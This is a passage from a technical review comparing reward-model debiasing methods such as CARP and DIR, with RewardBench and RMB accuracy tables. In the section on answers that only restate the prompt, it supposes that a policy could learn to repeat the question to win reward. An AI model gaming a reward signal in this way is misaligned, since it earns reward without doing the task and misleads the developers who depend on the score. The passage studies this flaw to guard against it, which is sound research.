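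Their Proposition 1 states that the new loss produces the ordinary reward minus k · s(x, y). If the threshold is ignored, this is correct for a model that can represent any function and minimises the loss exactly. But it evidently doesn't describe the actual reward model well. With k at 64,000, the decoder's error would outweigh the ordinary reward on most pairs, and the decoder did no better than chance at telling chosen from rejected responses, yet the reward model was right on 86.83% of RewardBench pairs.

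#### Results

Lu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 reward models on 70,000 pairs. They also trained RRM on the same data, after adapting its tie rule to scalar models. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent, and its last column is the share of all pairs ranked correctly.

| Model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.22 |
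| 9B, RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 85.93 |
| 9B, CARP | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 86.83 |
| 2B, ordinary | 97.77 | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 72.46 |
| 2B, RRM | 96.37 | 57.24 | 68.92 | 79.52 | 75.51 |
| 2B, CARP | 96.93 | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 74.54 |

CARP's improvement from 83.22% to 86.83% comes mostly from reasoning and difficult chat. CARP beats RRM by less than a point with the larger model and scores below it with the smaller one. Lu and colleagues also chose k by its results on RewardBench, which favours CARP somewhat. The choice matters because the larger model scored only 83.04% with k at 4,000, slightly below ordinary training.

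CARP loses accuracy on safety because the decoder tends to score correct refusals as off topic. The smaller model's safety accuracy was 83.24% with ordinary training, 79.05% with CARP at the chosen threshold, and 65.68% with a threshold too high to have much effect.

In best-of-8 sampling, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.31% to 49.94%. It had a larger effect on rewritten responses. Between a long and a short version of the same helpful answer, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model's choices split about 25 to 75, and CARP's split 48 to 52. When one long answer stayed on topic and another drifted, CARP preferred the first 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0%. These tests vary the response but not the prompt, so they are evidence about length bias and relevance, but not about whether preferences reverse when the prompt changes.

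#### An answer that only restates the prompt

The score s(x, y) does not require the response to answer the question. For example, "You would like to know, in one sentence, why the sky looks blue" is not an answer, but it contains almost everything a decoder needs to reconstruct the prompt. Its reconstruction error could easily be lower than that of a correct explanation of how air scatters light.

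Two things might limit the damage. The decoder learned from real answers, so it may handle a bare restatement badly. Human preferences still determine which response wins each training pair, and annotators would normally reject a bare restatement. But if few of the rejected responses are restatements, the reward model has little chance to learn that annotators reject them.

Lu and colleagues did not test responses that restate the prompt, though they acknowledge that the score may reward responses that are on topic but false. In their example, a question about whether tacos are Mexican, both the original answer and a gushing rewrite mistakenly claim that tacos are called burritos in some places. The decoder's error is slightly lower for the plainer original (0.7713) than for the rewrite (0.7767), but the decoder cannot detect the mistake. A simple check would compare the reward model's scores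 for restatements and short correct answers, before and after adding the decoder. The risk is greatest in policy training, where a policy might learn to open every response by repeating the question.

### DIR and the removal of named cues

DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models) is the method of *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. Developers label each pair with an attribute b, such as which response is longer, and the reward model maximises

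MI(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · MI(preference; b).

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss stands in for the first part. For the second, DIR trains a small network to predict b from the reward model's internal representations of the two responses, each read together with the prompt. It then uses a penalty to change those representations so that b is harder to predict. The penalty is the log-probability the network gives to the pair's true label, minus its average log-probability for that pair over all the labels in the batch. If half the pairs in a batch have each label, the penalty is 1.10 when the network gives every true label a probability of 0.9, and zero when it does no better than chance.

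Earlier methods often reduced the linear correlation between the score and an attribute. This can miss scores that rise and then fall with length, as when a reward model prefers answers of 200 tokens to answers of either 100 or 300. Mutual information can capture such patterns. The paper tests length, formatting and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and reports consistent improvements over earlier debiasing methods.

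DIR does not require the reward model to use the prompt. A score of the form g(y) + c(x) would satisfy its penalty as long as g did not reveal the named attribute.

The penalty could also make it harder for the reward model to use a cue when the prompt calls for it. Suppose half of users want a long answer and half a short one, and a reward model always picks correctly. Across all prompts, it chooses the longer response half the time, so its preference carries no information about which response is longer. The objective above would not penalise this model. But DIR's practical penalty applies to the internal representations, which must encode length for the model to judge whether a response meets a request for one sentence, so DIR would penalise the model for information it needs. The severity depends on the weight λ, and testing the trained model on prompts that specify a length would show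 whether the problem matters in practice.

### Comparing the evidence

The gains from these methods cannot be ranked across papers, because the starting models, training data and benchmarks differ. Even the two most similar experiments are not comparable. Dou and colleagues and Zang both trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on HH-RLHF and tested them on RMB, with the following accuracy in per cent:

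| Reward model | RMB helpfulness | RMB harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model in the AttnRM experiment | 56.24 | 66.68 |
| AttnRM | 58.08 | 68.31 |
| Ordinary model in the interaction distillation experiment | 56.71 | 56.63 |
| Interaction distillation | 57.11 | 59.07 |

Interaction distillation improved harmlessness over its own baseline slightly more than AttnRM did. AttnRM's harmlessness score was nine points higher, but its baseline was already ten points higher. The two experiments started from different versions of Llama 3, and their training settings may also have differed.

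Direct tests with changed prompts are scarce. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that DARM is more robust to variation in the prompt, the closest any of these papers comes to claiming such a result. Dou and colleagues deleted and edited prompts to diagnose the ordinary reward model, but their main results do not repeat those tests on AttnRM. Lu and colleagues rewrote only the responses. Zang relied on RewardBench, RMB and the quality of the trained policies. The reward model benchmarks used for DIR (RewardBench and RM-Bench) have a fixed winner for each comparison. A reversal dataset such as RPR would provide a common test that a reward of the form g(y) + c(x) could not pass.
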